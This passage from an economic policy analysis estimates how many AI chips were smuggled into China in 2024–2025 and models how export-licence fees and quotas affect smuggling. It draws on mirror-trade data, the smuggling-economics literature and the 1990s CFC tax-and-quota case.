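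Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, and mostly between 204 and 12,000 chips a year for each. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch scales up the result by assuming that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers. That would raise the total in the example to about 146,000.

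Estimates based on resale evidence could err in either direction. Dealers may advertise chips they don't have, and researchers may count a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another. Imports that a company arranges for itself leave little trace, and a handful of very large dealers could sell more than all the others combined. Epoch's median estimate from the resale evidence is about 700,000 H100-equivalents across 2024 and 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

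Epoch then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion evidence because it contains more specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. These figures cover only chips physically moved into the country, so they leave out remote access.

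The combined range is narrower than either original range because averaging tends to cancel out errors. Errors cancel less when both estimates share them, and these two estimates draw on some of the same reporting. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, although they account for only about 9,000 H100-equivalents. The larger risk is that both estimates miss the same chips, such as those from a scheme that supplied a single Chinese company and left no trace for prosecutors or journalists.

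### Comparing the estimates

Grunewald and Fist had made a similar estimate for 2024 alone. They started from reports by six news outlets, including accounts of single orders worth $120 million and $103 million, and built a model of the two types of route described above. Their median estimate was about 140,000 chips, but the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS also looked for sellers online and found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave details of their stock, the listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that this data is patchy and probably unreliable. The total also measures stock on a given date, so it can't be compared directly with the number of chips smuggled in a year.

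ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table shows medians from Epoch's comparison of the three estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
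| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The medians of the three estimates are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures, Epoch based its resale estimate largely on the CNAS method, and all three rely on much the same press reports.

The Epoch and CNAS estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch assumes that smugglers brought in more H100s and H200s in 2024, and fewer of the older A100s, than CNAS did. For 2025, Epoch assumes that about half the smuggled chips were from the newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200.

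The range is wide enough to change whether trading licences for an end to smuggling would raise or lower China's chip supply. If all of the nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved by May 2026 arrived within a year, they would more than replace the chips smuggled in 2025 on Epoch's median estimate. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch's range, about 1.3 million, ending it in exchange for those licences would reduce China's total supply.

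### Comparing customs records from both sides

Every lawful shipment between two countries should appear twice in trade statistics, as an export from one and an import into the other. Mirror-trade analysis compares the two entries, which can reveal goods that one country failed to record.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Isabel Juniewicz, Epoch, September 2026) applies this method. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

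Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap. An exporter breaking American rules has reason to disguise the goods when they leave Malaysia, while a Chinese importer has less reason to do so because selling the chips in China is legal. The two Malaysian seizures fit this pattern, since the shippers had declared the servers as components. Servers declared this way would not appear in Malaysia's server export figures.

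There are also several innocent explanations:

- **Freight and insurance.** Import values usually include these costs and export values usually don't. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the difference as a small markup. Even 10 percent would add only $60 million to Malaysia's $0.6 billion.
- **Timing.** Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and fall into different years. Over a two-year period, this should affect only a small part of the total.
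- **Trade through a third place.** If a Malaysian-made server goes to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China may record it as coming from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore or Hong Kong. CFR notes that trade through Hong Kong has produced a similar gap between American and Chinese figures.
- **Classification.** Malaysia might record a shipment as computer parts while China records it as servers, without anyone intending to deceive.

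Trade through a third place is the hardest of these to rule out, because Malaysia lawfully makes many servers. According to TrendForce (2025), Super Micro's new plant in the Malaysian state of Johor can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also has a large operation there. Many servers contain no advanced chips and can go to China without a licence.

Prices would help distinguish between the explanations. The servers in the alleged Earthmade transaction cost about $280,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. If China's records showed imports from Malaysia at similar prices, smuggling would be more likely. An analyst could also check whether Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong were large enough to account for the missing $3.2 billion.

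If the entire gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, using the ratio of value to computing power that Epoch applied to the Super Micro case. Adding this to Epoch's 660,000 could count many of the same chips twice. The figure is also not an upper limit, because it would miss servers that went to China through other countries or that importers disguised on arrival.

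### Whether diversion rose after the H20 stop

When the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies lost their main lawful source of Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over the next three months. Epoch converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One seller reportedly accounted for $400 million of the total.

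The Financial Times's count of 24,000 chips shows that smuggling was substantial during the ban, but not that it had increased, because the newspaper did not publish a matching figure for the three months before. Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is equivalent to about 42,000 chips a quarter. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the newspaper presumably missed some of the trade. On these numbers, smuggling during the ban was higher than in an average quarter of 2024 only if the newspaper found less than about 57 percent of it.

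Epoch's median estimate of the number of chips diverted each year rises by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, and triples when measured in H100-equivalents. But Epoch used the Financial Times report to set a higher limit on dealers' sales during the months of the ban, so its estimates are not independent evidence of a surge in that period.

Even if smuggling did rise, the H20 stop might not have been the cause. The B200 was reaching the market at about the same time, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case date the first B200 diversions to April 2025, the month of the stop. The B200 is much more powerful than the H20 and had never been legal to sell in China, so some buyers would have wanted it even if they could still get H20s.

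Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were already growing before April. They reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies were buying ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in May, and some of the equipment may have been meant for lawful data centres in Malaysia. Any rise in smuggling that spring could have been part of the same rush to buy before May.

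Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, according to Epoch, which offers some support for a causal link. But China soon restricted imports of the H20, and Epoch could not tell whether smuggling recovered as a result. Monthly figures for each type of chip would allow a better test. If the H20 ban drove buyers to smugglers, sales of smuggled chips that could replace the H20 should have risen more in April, and fallen more in July, than sales of smuggled B200s.

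## Predicting how smuggling responds to fees and quotas

The H20 episode doesn't show how much smuggling grows when lawful supply shrinks. A small economic model can show what that growth depends on, though not how large it is, and it separates the effect of a fee from the effect of a quota (a limit on licensed supply).

### A market with two sources of chips

The numbers in this model are illustrative round figures, not estimates of the real market, and they differ from those in the earlier invented example. Prices are in thousands of dollars and quantities in thousands of chips a year.

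Buyers in the restricted market pay

*p* = 60 − 0.04*Q*

where *p* is the price of a chip and *Q* is the number of chips that arrive by every route. The keenest buyer would pay $60,000. Each further thousand chips must go to buyers who value them a little less, so the price drops by $40. The world price is 20, and at that price buyers would want 1 million chips.

The cost of delivering one more smuggled chip is

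24 + 0.04*S*

where *S* is the number of chips smuggled. The 24 consists of the world price, which a smuggler pays like anyone else, and $4,000 for the cheapest way of getting a chip in. That covers middlemen, false papers, detours and the occasional lost shipment. The cost then rises by $40 for each further thousand chips, because smugglers use the cheapest routes first. To expand, they have to find less reliable middlemen or send shipments large enough to attract attention.

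Under a total ban every chip is smuggled, so *Q* equals *S*. Smugglers keep adding chips as long as the price exceeds the cost of the next one. They stop when 60 − 0.04*S* equals 24 + 0.04*S*, at 450,000 chips and a price of $42,000. Profit per chip falls from $18,000 on the first chip to zero on the last, and smugglers make about $4 billion in total.

### What each licensed chip displaces

Now suppose the government licenses *L* thousand chips and all of them arrive. The total becomes *L* + *S*, and smuggling stops growing where

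60 − 0.04(*L* + *S*) = 24 + 0.04*S*

Solving for *S*, and then for the price, gives

*S* = 450 − 0.5*L* and *p* = 42 − 0.02*L*

Each additional licensed chip lowers the price enough to displace half a smuggled chip, so the total rises by half a chip. For example, an extra thousand licensed chips lower the price by $20, which makes the 500 chips that are most expensive to smuggle unprofitable.

| Chips licensed | Price | Chips smuggled | All chips arriving |
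|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $42,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| 200,000 | $38,000 | 350,000 | 550,000 |
| 400,000 | $34,000 | 250,000 | 650,000 |
| 900,000 | $24,000 | 0 | 900,000 |

Smuggling ends when the government licenses 900,000 chips, slightly fewer than the million that buyers want at the world price. The remaining shortage raises the price by only $4,000, which is too little to cover the cost of even the cheapest smuggling route.

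Licences reduce smugglers' profits faster than they reduce smuggling. The first 200,000 licensed chips cut the number smuggled by 22 percent, but they cut smugglers' combined profit by about 40 percent, to $2.45 billion, because each chip still smuggled also sells for less.

The displacement ratio of one half comes from the two slopes. If the price falls by *b* for each extra unit sold, and the cost of smuggling rises by *g* for each extra unit smuggled, then

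displacement ratio = *b* ÷ (*b* + *g*)

Here both slopes are 0.04. Each licensed chip would displace 0.8 of a smuggled one if smugglers could expand easily (*g* = 0.01), but only 0.2 if they were already close to their limits (*g* = 0.16). The earlier invented example had a ratio of 0.2, which implies that smuggling costs rise four times as steeply as the price falls.

Enforcement that makes it harder for smugglers to expand reduces smuggling, but it also reduces the number of smuggled chips that each licensed chip displaces. Licensed chips then add nearly their full number to the restricted country's total. Enforcement that adds the same cost to every smuggled chip doesn't have this side effect, because it doesn't change how steeply the cost per chip rises as smugglers expand.

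### When a fee causes smuggling

With 200,000 chips licensed, a chip sells for $38,000 inside the country, $18,000 above the world price. If the government charges nothing, the seller or the buyer keeps that $18,000 as scarcity rent. A fee transfers some of the rent to the government but doesn't change the number of lawful chips, the cost of smuggling, the market price, or the number of chips smuggled. Sellers can't add the fee to the price, because buyers can already get smuggled chips for $38,000.

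Any fee from zero to $18,000 therefore leaves smuggling at 350,000 chips. An $18,000 fee takes all the rent, so a higher fee raises the price of chips. At a fee of $20,000, a lawful chip costs $40,000, and smugglers can profitably deliver up to 400,000 chips at that price. Buyers want 500,000 chips at $40,000, so only 100,000 licensed chips are sold, which is half the quota.

| Fee | Price | Licensed chips sold | Chips smuggled | Government revenue |
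|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $38,000 | 200,000 | 350,000 | $0 |
| $5,000 | $38,000 | 200,000 | 350,000 | $1.0 billion |
| $18,000 | $38,000 | 200,000 | 350,000 | $3.6 billion |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | $2.0 billion |
| $22,000 | $42,000 | 0 | 450,000 | $0 |

The evasion-proof fee in this model equals the whole scarcity rent, 22 − 0.02*L*, and falls by $1,000 for every additional 50,000 chips licensed. In the earlier example the fee was lower than the rent, because a licensed buyer could use an unused smuggling route that cost less than the market price. Here smugglers already use every such route, so a buyer who took one over would displace another customer and total smuggling wouldn't change.

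When no quota binds, there is no scarcity rent, and the fee raises the price by its full amount. The first smuggled chip costs $4,000 more than the world price, so any fee above $4,000 causes smuggling. At a fee of $5,000, which is 25 percent of the world price, buyers pay $25,000 per chip and want 875,000 chips, of which smugglers deliver 25,000. Each further $1,000 on the fee adds 25,000 smuggled chips and reduces lawful sales by 50,000.

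The same 25 percent fee can therefore have no effect on smuggling or cause smuggling where there would otherwise be none, depending on the number of licences. Raising a tight quota while keeping the fee constant will usually reduce smuggling, but past a certain point the smuggling that remains is due entirely to the fee.

### Fees that differ between destinations

The $4,000 threshold assumes that smugglers can buy chips in a country where sales carry no fee. If the government charged $5,000 on sales to the restricted country and nothing on sales to Malaysia, a buyer could save $1,000 by ordering through Malaysia and paying a smuggler $4,000. If it charged $5,000 on both, the cheapest smuggled chip would cost $29,000 and a lawful one $25,000, so the fee would give buyers no reason to smuggle.

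In this model, a fee on the restricted country causes smuggling only when it exceeds the fee elsewhere by more than $4,000. A uniform fee would remove that incentive to smuggle, but it would also tax a much larger number of lawful buyers in third countries.

Renting chips abroad can be a cheaper way to avoid a fee than smuggling, because the chips never have to cross the restricted border. If Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 100,000 chips abroad and a new rule ends the arrangement, their demand for chips at home rises by 100,000 at every price. With 200,000 chips licensed, smuggling then rises from 350,000 to 400,000. Smuggled chips replace half the lost computing power, the same share as when licences are cut.

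Closing the rental route may also make chips cheaper for smugglers to buy. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers offered thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, in the days after the American remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. People familiar with the offers told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres renting to Chinese companies. If such sales lowered the price smugglers pay by $2,000, smuggling in the model would rise by another 25,000 chips. However, Asian data centres were also trying to rent some of the capacity to American customers, which is lawful.

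### Why smugglers and lawful traders share a market

The basic model follows *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973), which brought smuggling into the economics of trade. Bhagwati and Hansen argued that smuggling does not always make a country better off, because it has real costs of its own, such as extra transport. A common view at the time was that smuggling must be beneficial because it evades taxes that hold back useful trade.

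The effect of a fee depends heavily on whether those costs rise with volume. If every smuggled chip cost $24,000 and no quota applied, a $3,000 fee would produce no smuggling, while a $5,000 fee would end lawful trade and bring in 900,000 smuggled chips. If costs rise with volume, lawful trade and smuggling can coexist at the same price. When they do, Bhagwati and Hansen found, smuggling always makes the country worse off.

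For example, with an $8,000 fee and no quota, buyers purchase 800,000 chips at $28,000 each, and smugglers supply 100,000 of them. Buyers gain nothing from the smuggling, because the price would be $28,000 without it. The government loses $800 million in fees, of which $600 million covers the extra cost of smuggling and $200 million becomes smugglers' profit.

That conclusion doesn't always hold. Deardorff and Stolper's *Effects of Smuggling* draws on African experience to describe four changes to the model that make smuggling beneficial. The conclusion also changes under a quota, where smuggling does lower the price. With 200,000 licensed chips, a chip in the model costs $38,000 with smuggling and would cost $52,000 without it. But these papers are about the welfare of a country that restricts its own trade. When the buyers are in a rival country, cheaper chips for them are what the controls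 are meant to prevent, so the papers' predictions about quantities apply better than their judgments about welfare.

Pitt (1979), in *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia*, the discussion paper behind a 1981 article, sought to explain why Indonesian traders exported some rubber lawfully even though they paid more for it at home than those exports earned. The earlier model couldn't explain this. Pitt argued that the lawful exports hid the smuggled ones. Much smuggling took place in daylight at official ports, where traders understated the weight or quality of a shipment, and a firm with almost no recorded exports would have attracted attention.

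The same logic can apply to a chip importer. Suppose a lawful chip costs $28,000 including the fee, and a firm that sells three lawful chips can hide one smuggled chip that costs $22,000. Its average cost is $26,500. If competition pushes the price down to that level, the firm loses $1,500 on each lawful chip and makes $4,500 on the smuggled one, which covers the losses. A firm that obeys the law can't match the price and leaves the market. Pitt calls the gap between the market price and the full lawful price "price disparity".

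Pitt concludes that smuggling can increase tax receipts, because firms that need lawful trade as cover may trade more goods lawfully than they would under perfect enforcement. Pitt also argues that a government has less reason to stop smuggling once traders have used up a quota, because the smuggled goods can no longer be traded lawfully and taxed instead. When Indonesia adopted a coffee export quota in 1962, price disparity for coffee rose from about 40–45 percent to more than 200 percent, which Pitt attributes to the quota and probably to slack enforcement. In the model, likewise, seizing a smuggled chip earns no extra fee once all 200,000 licensed chips have been sold.

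Pitt represented all the hazards of smuggling with a single cost function. Martin and Panagariya (1984), in *Smuggling, trade, and price disparity*, included the risk of detection in each firm's decision. Price disparity then depends on what affects that risk. If a firm is less likely to be caught when it does more lawful trade, the market price falls below the full lawful price, as in Pitt's account. If the risk depends only on the amount smuggled, lawful trade and smuggling coexist at the full lawful price, as in Bhagwati and Hansen's account.

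In Pitt's model and in Martin and Panagariya's, when firms use lawful trade as cover for smuggling, competition is so strong that they drive out fully honest firms. *Smuggling, Camouflaging, and Market Structure* (Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, 1988), a working paper that became a journal article in 1991, instead assumes that firms are few enough to influence the price and that some can smuggle more cheaply than others, perhaps because they know the right suppliers or officials. A firm smuggles if the tax on a unit exceeds its own cost of evading it. The others stay honest and still make a profit, because limited competition keeps the price above the full cost of lawful trade. The paper found this pattern consistent with American cigarette sales.

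This description fits chips better, since the trade runs through a limited number of server makers and large distributors. It also makes prices harder to interpret. A market price below the full lawful cost implies that every firm is smuggling, but a price above that cost is compatible with some smuggling or none. So the high price that a Chinese university paid for two H200 cards in October 2026 doesn't show whether its supplier bought them lawfully.

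Jensen and colleagues also predict that when the tax rises, honest firms import less, while firms that smuggle import more and smuggle a larger share. Total imports and the price could each rise or fall. The small model's prediction that a higher fee always reduces the total where no quota binds therefore depends on its assumption of strong competition.

Differences between firms help explain why smuggling costs rise with volume. Fausti (1991), in *Smuggling and Parallel Markets for Exports*, assumes that firms vary in their tolerance of risk, so each has its own threshold tax above which it will break the law. In the chip model, the least cautious firm has a threshold of $4,000, and more cautious firms start smuggling as the fee rises further. If many large companies had similar thresholds, smuggling would rise suddenly once the fee reached that level.

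### Licensed H200s and smuggled newer chips

The model treats all chips as interchangeable, but the United States licenses the H200 for China while smugglers also carry newer Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300. After Washington eased its restrictions on the weaker H20 in July 2025, DigiTimes reported that Chinese demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained strong and that servers with eight B200s were selling at a 50 percent markup.

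Suppose each licensed chip satisfies only a fraction *k* of the demand for a smuggled one. The displacement ratio then becomes

*k* × *b* ÷ (*b* + *g*)

If *k* is 0.4, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Licensing 200,000 chips would leave 410,000 smuggled instead of 350,000.

Chinese buyers accept older chips when they have to. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price since late 2025, to as much as $82,000, and that companies were modifying gaming processors for AI work (*China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). The rise in A100 prices alone is weak evidence of substitution, since the crackdown would also have made A100s harder to smuggle. The modified gaming processors are better evidence, because companies would not choose them if suitable chips were available at a reasonable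 price. So *k* is probably well above zero for running existing models, though it may be much lower for a company trying to train a leading one.

Besides any difference in performance, lawful chips carry less risk of sanctions. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware directly on their books for fear of American sanctions. If such a company would pay $3,000 more for an otherwise identical licensed chip, it would tolerate a fee of up to $7,000 in the model, instead of $4,000, before smuggling became attractive. Large companies with overseas business are therefore easier to keep within the law than small dealers with little to lose.

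### When Nvidia sets the price

The model also assumes that sellers of lawful chips compete until the price before the fee equals the world price. But Rajaraman and colleagues note that Nvidia has few close rivals in a market led by a small number of American designers. Nvidia can therefore choose to sell fewer chips at a higher price.

Suppose a single seller maximises its profit in the restricted country and can get $20,000 elsewhere for each chip it doesn't sell there. Even with unlimited licences and no fee, it would sell only 550,000 chips, at $31,000 each. That markup would lead smugglers to bring in 175,000 chips, whereas they would have no market if sellers competed.

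Such a seller absorbs part of any fee. With unlimited licences, a $5,000 fee would raise the price by only $2,500 and smuggling by 62,500 chips. Under a quota, however, the range of fees that don't increase smuggling is narrower than with competing sellers. With 200,000 chips licensed, the seller would fill the quota only if the fee were $14,000 or less. Above that, it would earn more by selling fewer chips at a higher price. At $18,000, a fee that would not increase smuggling if sellers competed, it would sell just 100,000 chips, and smuggling would rise to 400,000.

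A company might charge less than this to win future business. Nvidia, for example, may care more about keeping Chinese developers on its products than about one year's profit. The closer its price is to the world price, the closer the safe limit on the fee is to $18,000.

### Stockpiles and blocked imports

Buyers can also purchase chips before they need them, so smuggling in any one year depends on what they expect to happen the next year. If buyers fear that licences will end, they may try to add 100,000 chips to their stocks. In the model, with 200,000 chips licensed, smuggling would rise from 350,000 to 400,000. If buyers then used up the stocks the following year, it would fall to 300,000. An analyst comparing the two years would see a large fall in smuggling even though the fee and quota hadn't changed.

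Nvidia's halt to licensed shipments in November 2026 gave buyers a reason to take this kind of precaution, since the company's forecast, according to Reuters, included no further licensed sales to China.

In the model, *L* is the number of licensed chips that reach users. If the United States licenses 200,000 chips and the buyers' government admits only 50,000, smuggling is 425,000 chips, rather than the 350,000 it would be if all of them were admitted. The H200s that AsiaOne reported waiting in Hong Kong displace smuggled chips only if buyers are willing to wait for them, and some may not be. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes companies looking for other suppliers while China held H200s at its border.

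Blocking imports might also make smuggling harder if customs officers inspect more shipments of every kind. If this added $2,000 to the cost of each smuggled chip, the number smuggled would fall from 425,000 to 400,000, which is still 50,000 more than if all the licensed chips had entered. An import block therefore tends to undo the benefit of licences, even when officers enforce it equally against licensed and smuggled chips, unless it raises smugglers' costs a great deal.

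### Licences as cover for smuggling

Pitt's account of lawful trade as cover poses a more basic problem for the model, in which licensing more chips can only reduce smuggling. Suppose each thousand licensed chips also lowers the cost of every smuggled chip by *h*, because smuggled goods become easier to hide. The displacement ratio is then

(*b* − *h*) ÷ (*b* + *g*)

If *h* is 0.01, or $10 for each thousand licensed chips, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.375. At 0.04 it falls to zero, and licences have no effect on smuggling. At 0.06 the ratio is negative, and licensing 200,000 chips would raise smuggling from 450,000 to 500,000 chips.

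Nobody has measured *h* for chips. Licensed H200s would probably give the most cover to smuggled H200s, which are also the chips they displace most directly. A Chinese data centre with 10,000 licensed H200s can explain another H200 to an inspector, but not a B300, and it can openly buy parts and hire technicians for the extra H200.

Lawful sales to third countries also give smugglers cover, and probably more of it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that American controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up, and the indictment in the Earthmade case alleges that false paperwork about the end user was enough to move servers through Malaysia and Singapore. A large lawful trade with those countries makes a smuggler's order look ordinary. This cover exists whether or not the United States licenses sales to China, so it affects how much smuggling occurs more than how smuggling responds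 to a new licence.

### What black-market prices reveal

The premium on smuggled chips can be used to check the model against the real market, because in the model it equals the highest fee that licensed buyers would pay without turning to smugglers. According to The Next Web (2026), a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million, or $1 million, in April 2026. The American list price was around $550,000, so at seven yuan to the dollar, the premium rose from about 4 percent to about 80 percent.

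The United States doesn't license B300s for China, but the figures suggest how quickly the safe limit on a fee can change. A 25 percent fee would have been well above the premium in late 2025 and far below it by April. The calculation is rough because large American customers may pay less than the list price, and the Chinese price may include tax.

By late November, sellers in China were asking as much as $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Buyers may pay much less than the asking price, and the highest asking price is a poor guide to the market. Even so, the direction of the change since 2025 is clear.

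The spring price increase is less clear as a sign of what happened to smuggling, because the Standard's sources attributed it both to the crackdown on smugglers and to strong demand, which have opposite effects on the number of chips smuggled. In the model, if enforcement under a total ban adds $10,000 to the cost of every smuggled chip, the price rises from $42,000 to $47,000 and smuggling falls from 450,000 chips to 325,000. If instead buyers become willing to pay $10,000 more for every chip, the price also rises to $47,000, but smuggling grows to 575,000 chips. Distinguishing between the two causes would require a count of the chips, such as dealers' sales over the same months.

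## Checking the prediction against other taxed and restricted goods

No published study appears to measure how chip smuggling responds to a fee. The United States has charged for licensed chips only since August 2025, lawful sales have been small and irregular, and estimates of smuggling are too rough to show any but a very large change. The best measurements come from other goods, each only partly similar to chips.

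| Goods | Charge on lawful trade | Limit on lawful supply | What the case can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, 1998 | Taxes averaging 36% | Not studied | Whether a higher charge increases evasion |
| American refrigerants, 1990s | A tax that rose every year | A quota that shrank to zero | How a charge and a quota work together |
| Ivory, 2008 | None | One lawful sale during a ban | Whether lawful supply displaces unlawful supply |

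### How evasion rises with the tax rate

The clearest measurement of a charge's effect comes from Chinese import taxes. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2003), Fisman and Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products in 1998, using the same mirror-trade analysis that Epoch later applied to Malaysian servers. They treated the gap between the two records as a sign of evasion and checked whether the gap was larger for products with higher combined tariffs and value-added tax.

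Each extra percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3 percent. If the true volume of imports stays the same, declared imports fall by 3 percent for each point added, so a tax increase raises revenue only while the rate is below about 33 percent. Above that level, the government loses more from evasion than it gains from the higher rate, and the average Chinese rate was already 36 percent.

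If this estimate applied directly to chips, raising the fee from 25 to 35 percent would cut declared sales by about a quarter and increase revenue by only about 4 percent. A fee of 50 percent, reportedly Trump's opening demand, would raise slightly less revenue than the 25 percent he settled for.

These figures are only a rough guide because the response varied with the tax rate. Fisman and Wei found little effect at low rates, a marked effect above 34 percent, and a weaker one at the highest rates. A fixed cost of evasion would explain the small effect at low rates, since importers would not evade the tax until it exceeded that cost. The chip model has a similar threshold, set by the cost of the cheapest smuggling route.

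Whether the American fee is above such a threshold depends on which taxes a smuggled chip avoids. The 25 percent American charge and then China's 13 percent value-added tax together add 41 percent to the price of a licensed H200, which is in the range where evasion rose fastest. But if the importer of a smuggled chip declares it honestly to Chinese customs, the value-added tax applies to that chip too. Smuggling then avoids only the 25 percent charge, and Fisman and Wei found little response at that rate.

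Much of the evasion was mislabelling. Importers declared highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower tax, so the gap for a product depended on the tax on similar products as well as its own. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this, each extra percentage point of tax on a product widened its gap by 5 to 8 percent, while each extra point on similar products narrowed it by 3 to 5 percent. They found no sign that importers were under-reporting total quantities.

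In 1996, China's highest and lowest taxes within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64 percent higher for the highest-taxed items. China made furniture taxes uniform the next year, and the difference in evasion shrank to about 3 percent.

This part of the evidence applies well to chips. The American fee depends mainly on a chip's destination, so naming a false destination is the equivalent of calling a chair a chair part. The furniture case supports the model's prediction that charging the same fee everywhere would remove the incentive to lie about the destination. Chip smugglers also mislabel the goods themselves, as the shippers of the servers seized in Malaysia allegedly did.

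Highly taxed products might be easier to smuggle, which would make the tax look more important than it is. To check, Fisman and Wei compared changes in tax rates between 1997 and 1998 with changes in the gap, and found a similar but slightly smaller effect.

Their trade data had a more obvious weakness. Hong Kong mostly re-exports goods from elsewhere, and Chinese customs sometimes recorded these as Hong Kong products. As a result, China on average recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded direct exports to China, which evasion can't explain. Fisman and Wei argue that these mistakes should not bias their result, because the same tax applied whichever origin customs recorded. That is a reasonable defence of a comparison across more than a thousand products, but it doesn't help with the Malaysian server figures, which consist of one gap for one type of product.

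The study covers taxes without quotas, which is the main limit on applying it to chips. It supports the prediction that a fee causes smuggling when buyers can get as many licences as they want, but it can't test the prediction that a moderate fee leaves smuggling unchanged when licences are scarce.

### A tax on top of a shrinking quota

From 1990, the United States combined a tax on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with a quota on how much companies could make or import. These chemicals cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners but damaged the ozone layer. In January 1996, the government banned new production and imports almost entirely.

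Boroshok's account of the production limit and the tax in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995* largely matches the model. The limit would have raised the price even without the tax, and the tax captured money that would otherwise have gone to producers.

| Year | Base tax per pound | Revenue from the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612 million |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million |

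Revenue fell by about a third while the tax rate rose by 60 percent. This was mostly the intended result of the policy, as companies switched to substitutes and the quota tightened. The quantity of taxed chemicals that companies sold or used in production fell from 375 million pounds to 135 million.

But some of the trade had moved to smugglers. By 1994 the tax was more than 200 percent of the cost of making CFCs, according to an industry group cited by ACHR News. In 1995 a lawful 30-pound tank cost about $250, and nearly two-thirds of that was tax. A smuggler could charge much less than the lawful price and still make a large profit.

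Industry and government jointly estimated smuggling at 40 million pounds a year, about a quarter of the quantity companies could lawfully produce and import. At $5.35 a pound, the tax on that much would have been $214 million, or two-fifths of what the government collected in 1995. The real loss was smaller, because some of the smugglers' customers would have bought substitutes rather than pay the full price.

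Smuggling also seems to have left part of the quota unused. DuPont, the largest American producer, said prices had fallen below what any lawful manufacturer could have charged, and it decided not to make its full allowance for 1995. It may have had other reasons to cut production, since its customers were moving to substitutes. In the chip model, a fee that exceeds the scarcity rent also leaves part of the quota unused.

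After the ban, scarcity replaced the tax as the main source of smugglers' profits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that a one-pound can of CFC-12, the type used in cars, cost $1.50 in Mexico and sold for as much as $18 in the United States. The tax had by then reached about $6 a pound, little more than a third of the difference, so smuggling would have remained very profitable without it. A government that cuts its chip fee but licenses too few chips should likewise expect smuggling to remain profitable.

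Smugglers relied on exemptions from the rules. CFCs passing through the United States to another country were not taxed, so some traders pretended to re-export shipments that they sold to American customers. In the largest early case, prosecutors in Miami convicted a woman of filing 34 false documents to hide almost 4,000 tons of CFCs, on which about $32 million in tax went unpaid. Others passed off new CFCs as used ones, which the government had exempted from the import quota in January 1994. The EPA responded by making importers of used CFCs apply for permission and document where the chemicals came from.

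It is less clear what reduced the trade. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes in a briefing how American authorities launched Operation Cool Breeze and uncovered a series of illegal shipments centred on Miami. Smugglers then shifted to the Mexican border. The Minnesota Daily quoted the head of US Customs comparing the shift to the pattern in drug seizures, with smugglers going wherever they met the least resistance.

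The EPA also put pressure on buyers by warning that customs could confiscate smuggled CFCs even if they came from a reputable distributor, and that buying them might lead to a tax audit. Even so, in 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* described the trade as one of the most intractable problems facing US Customs.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, set up national licensing systems for imports and exports, according to EIA's *Risk Assessment of Illegal Trade in HCFCs*. This let officials compare what one country said it had shipped with what another had agreed to receive. EIA's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* estimates that smugglers moved 40,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1990s, a fifth of all CFC trade, and 14,000 tonnes into developing countries in 2006. These figures are weak evidence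 of how well the licences worked, because they cover different areas and demand was falling as old equipment wore out.

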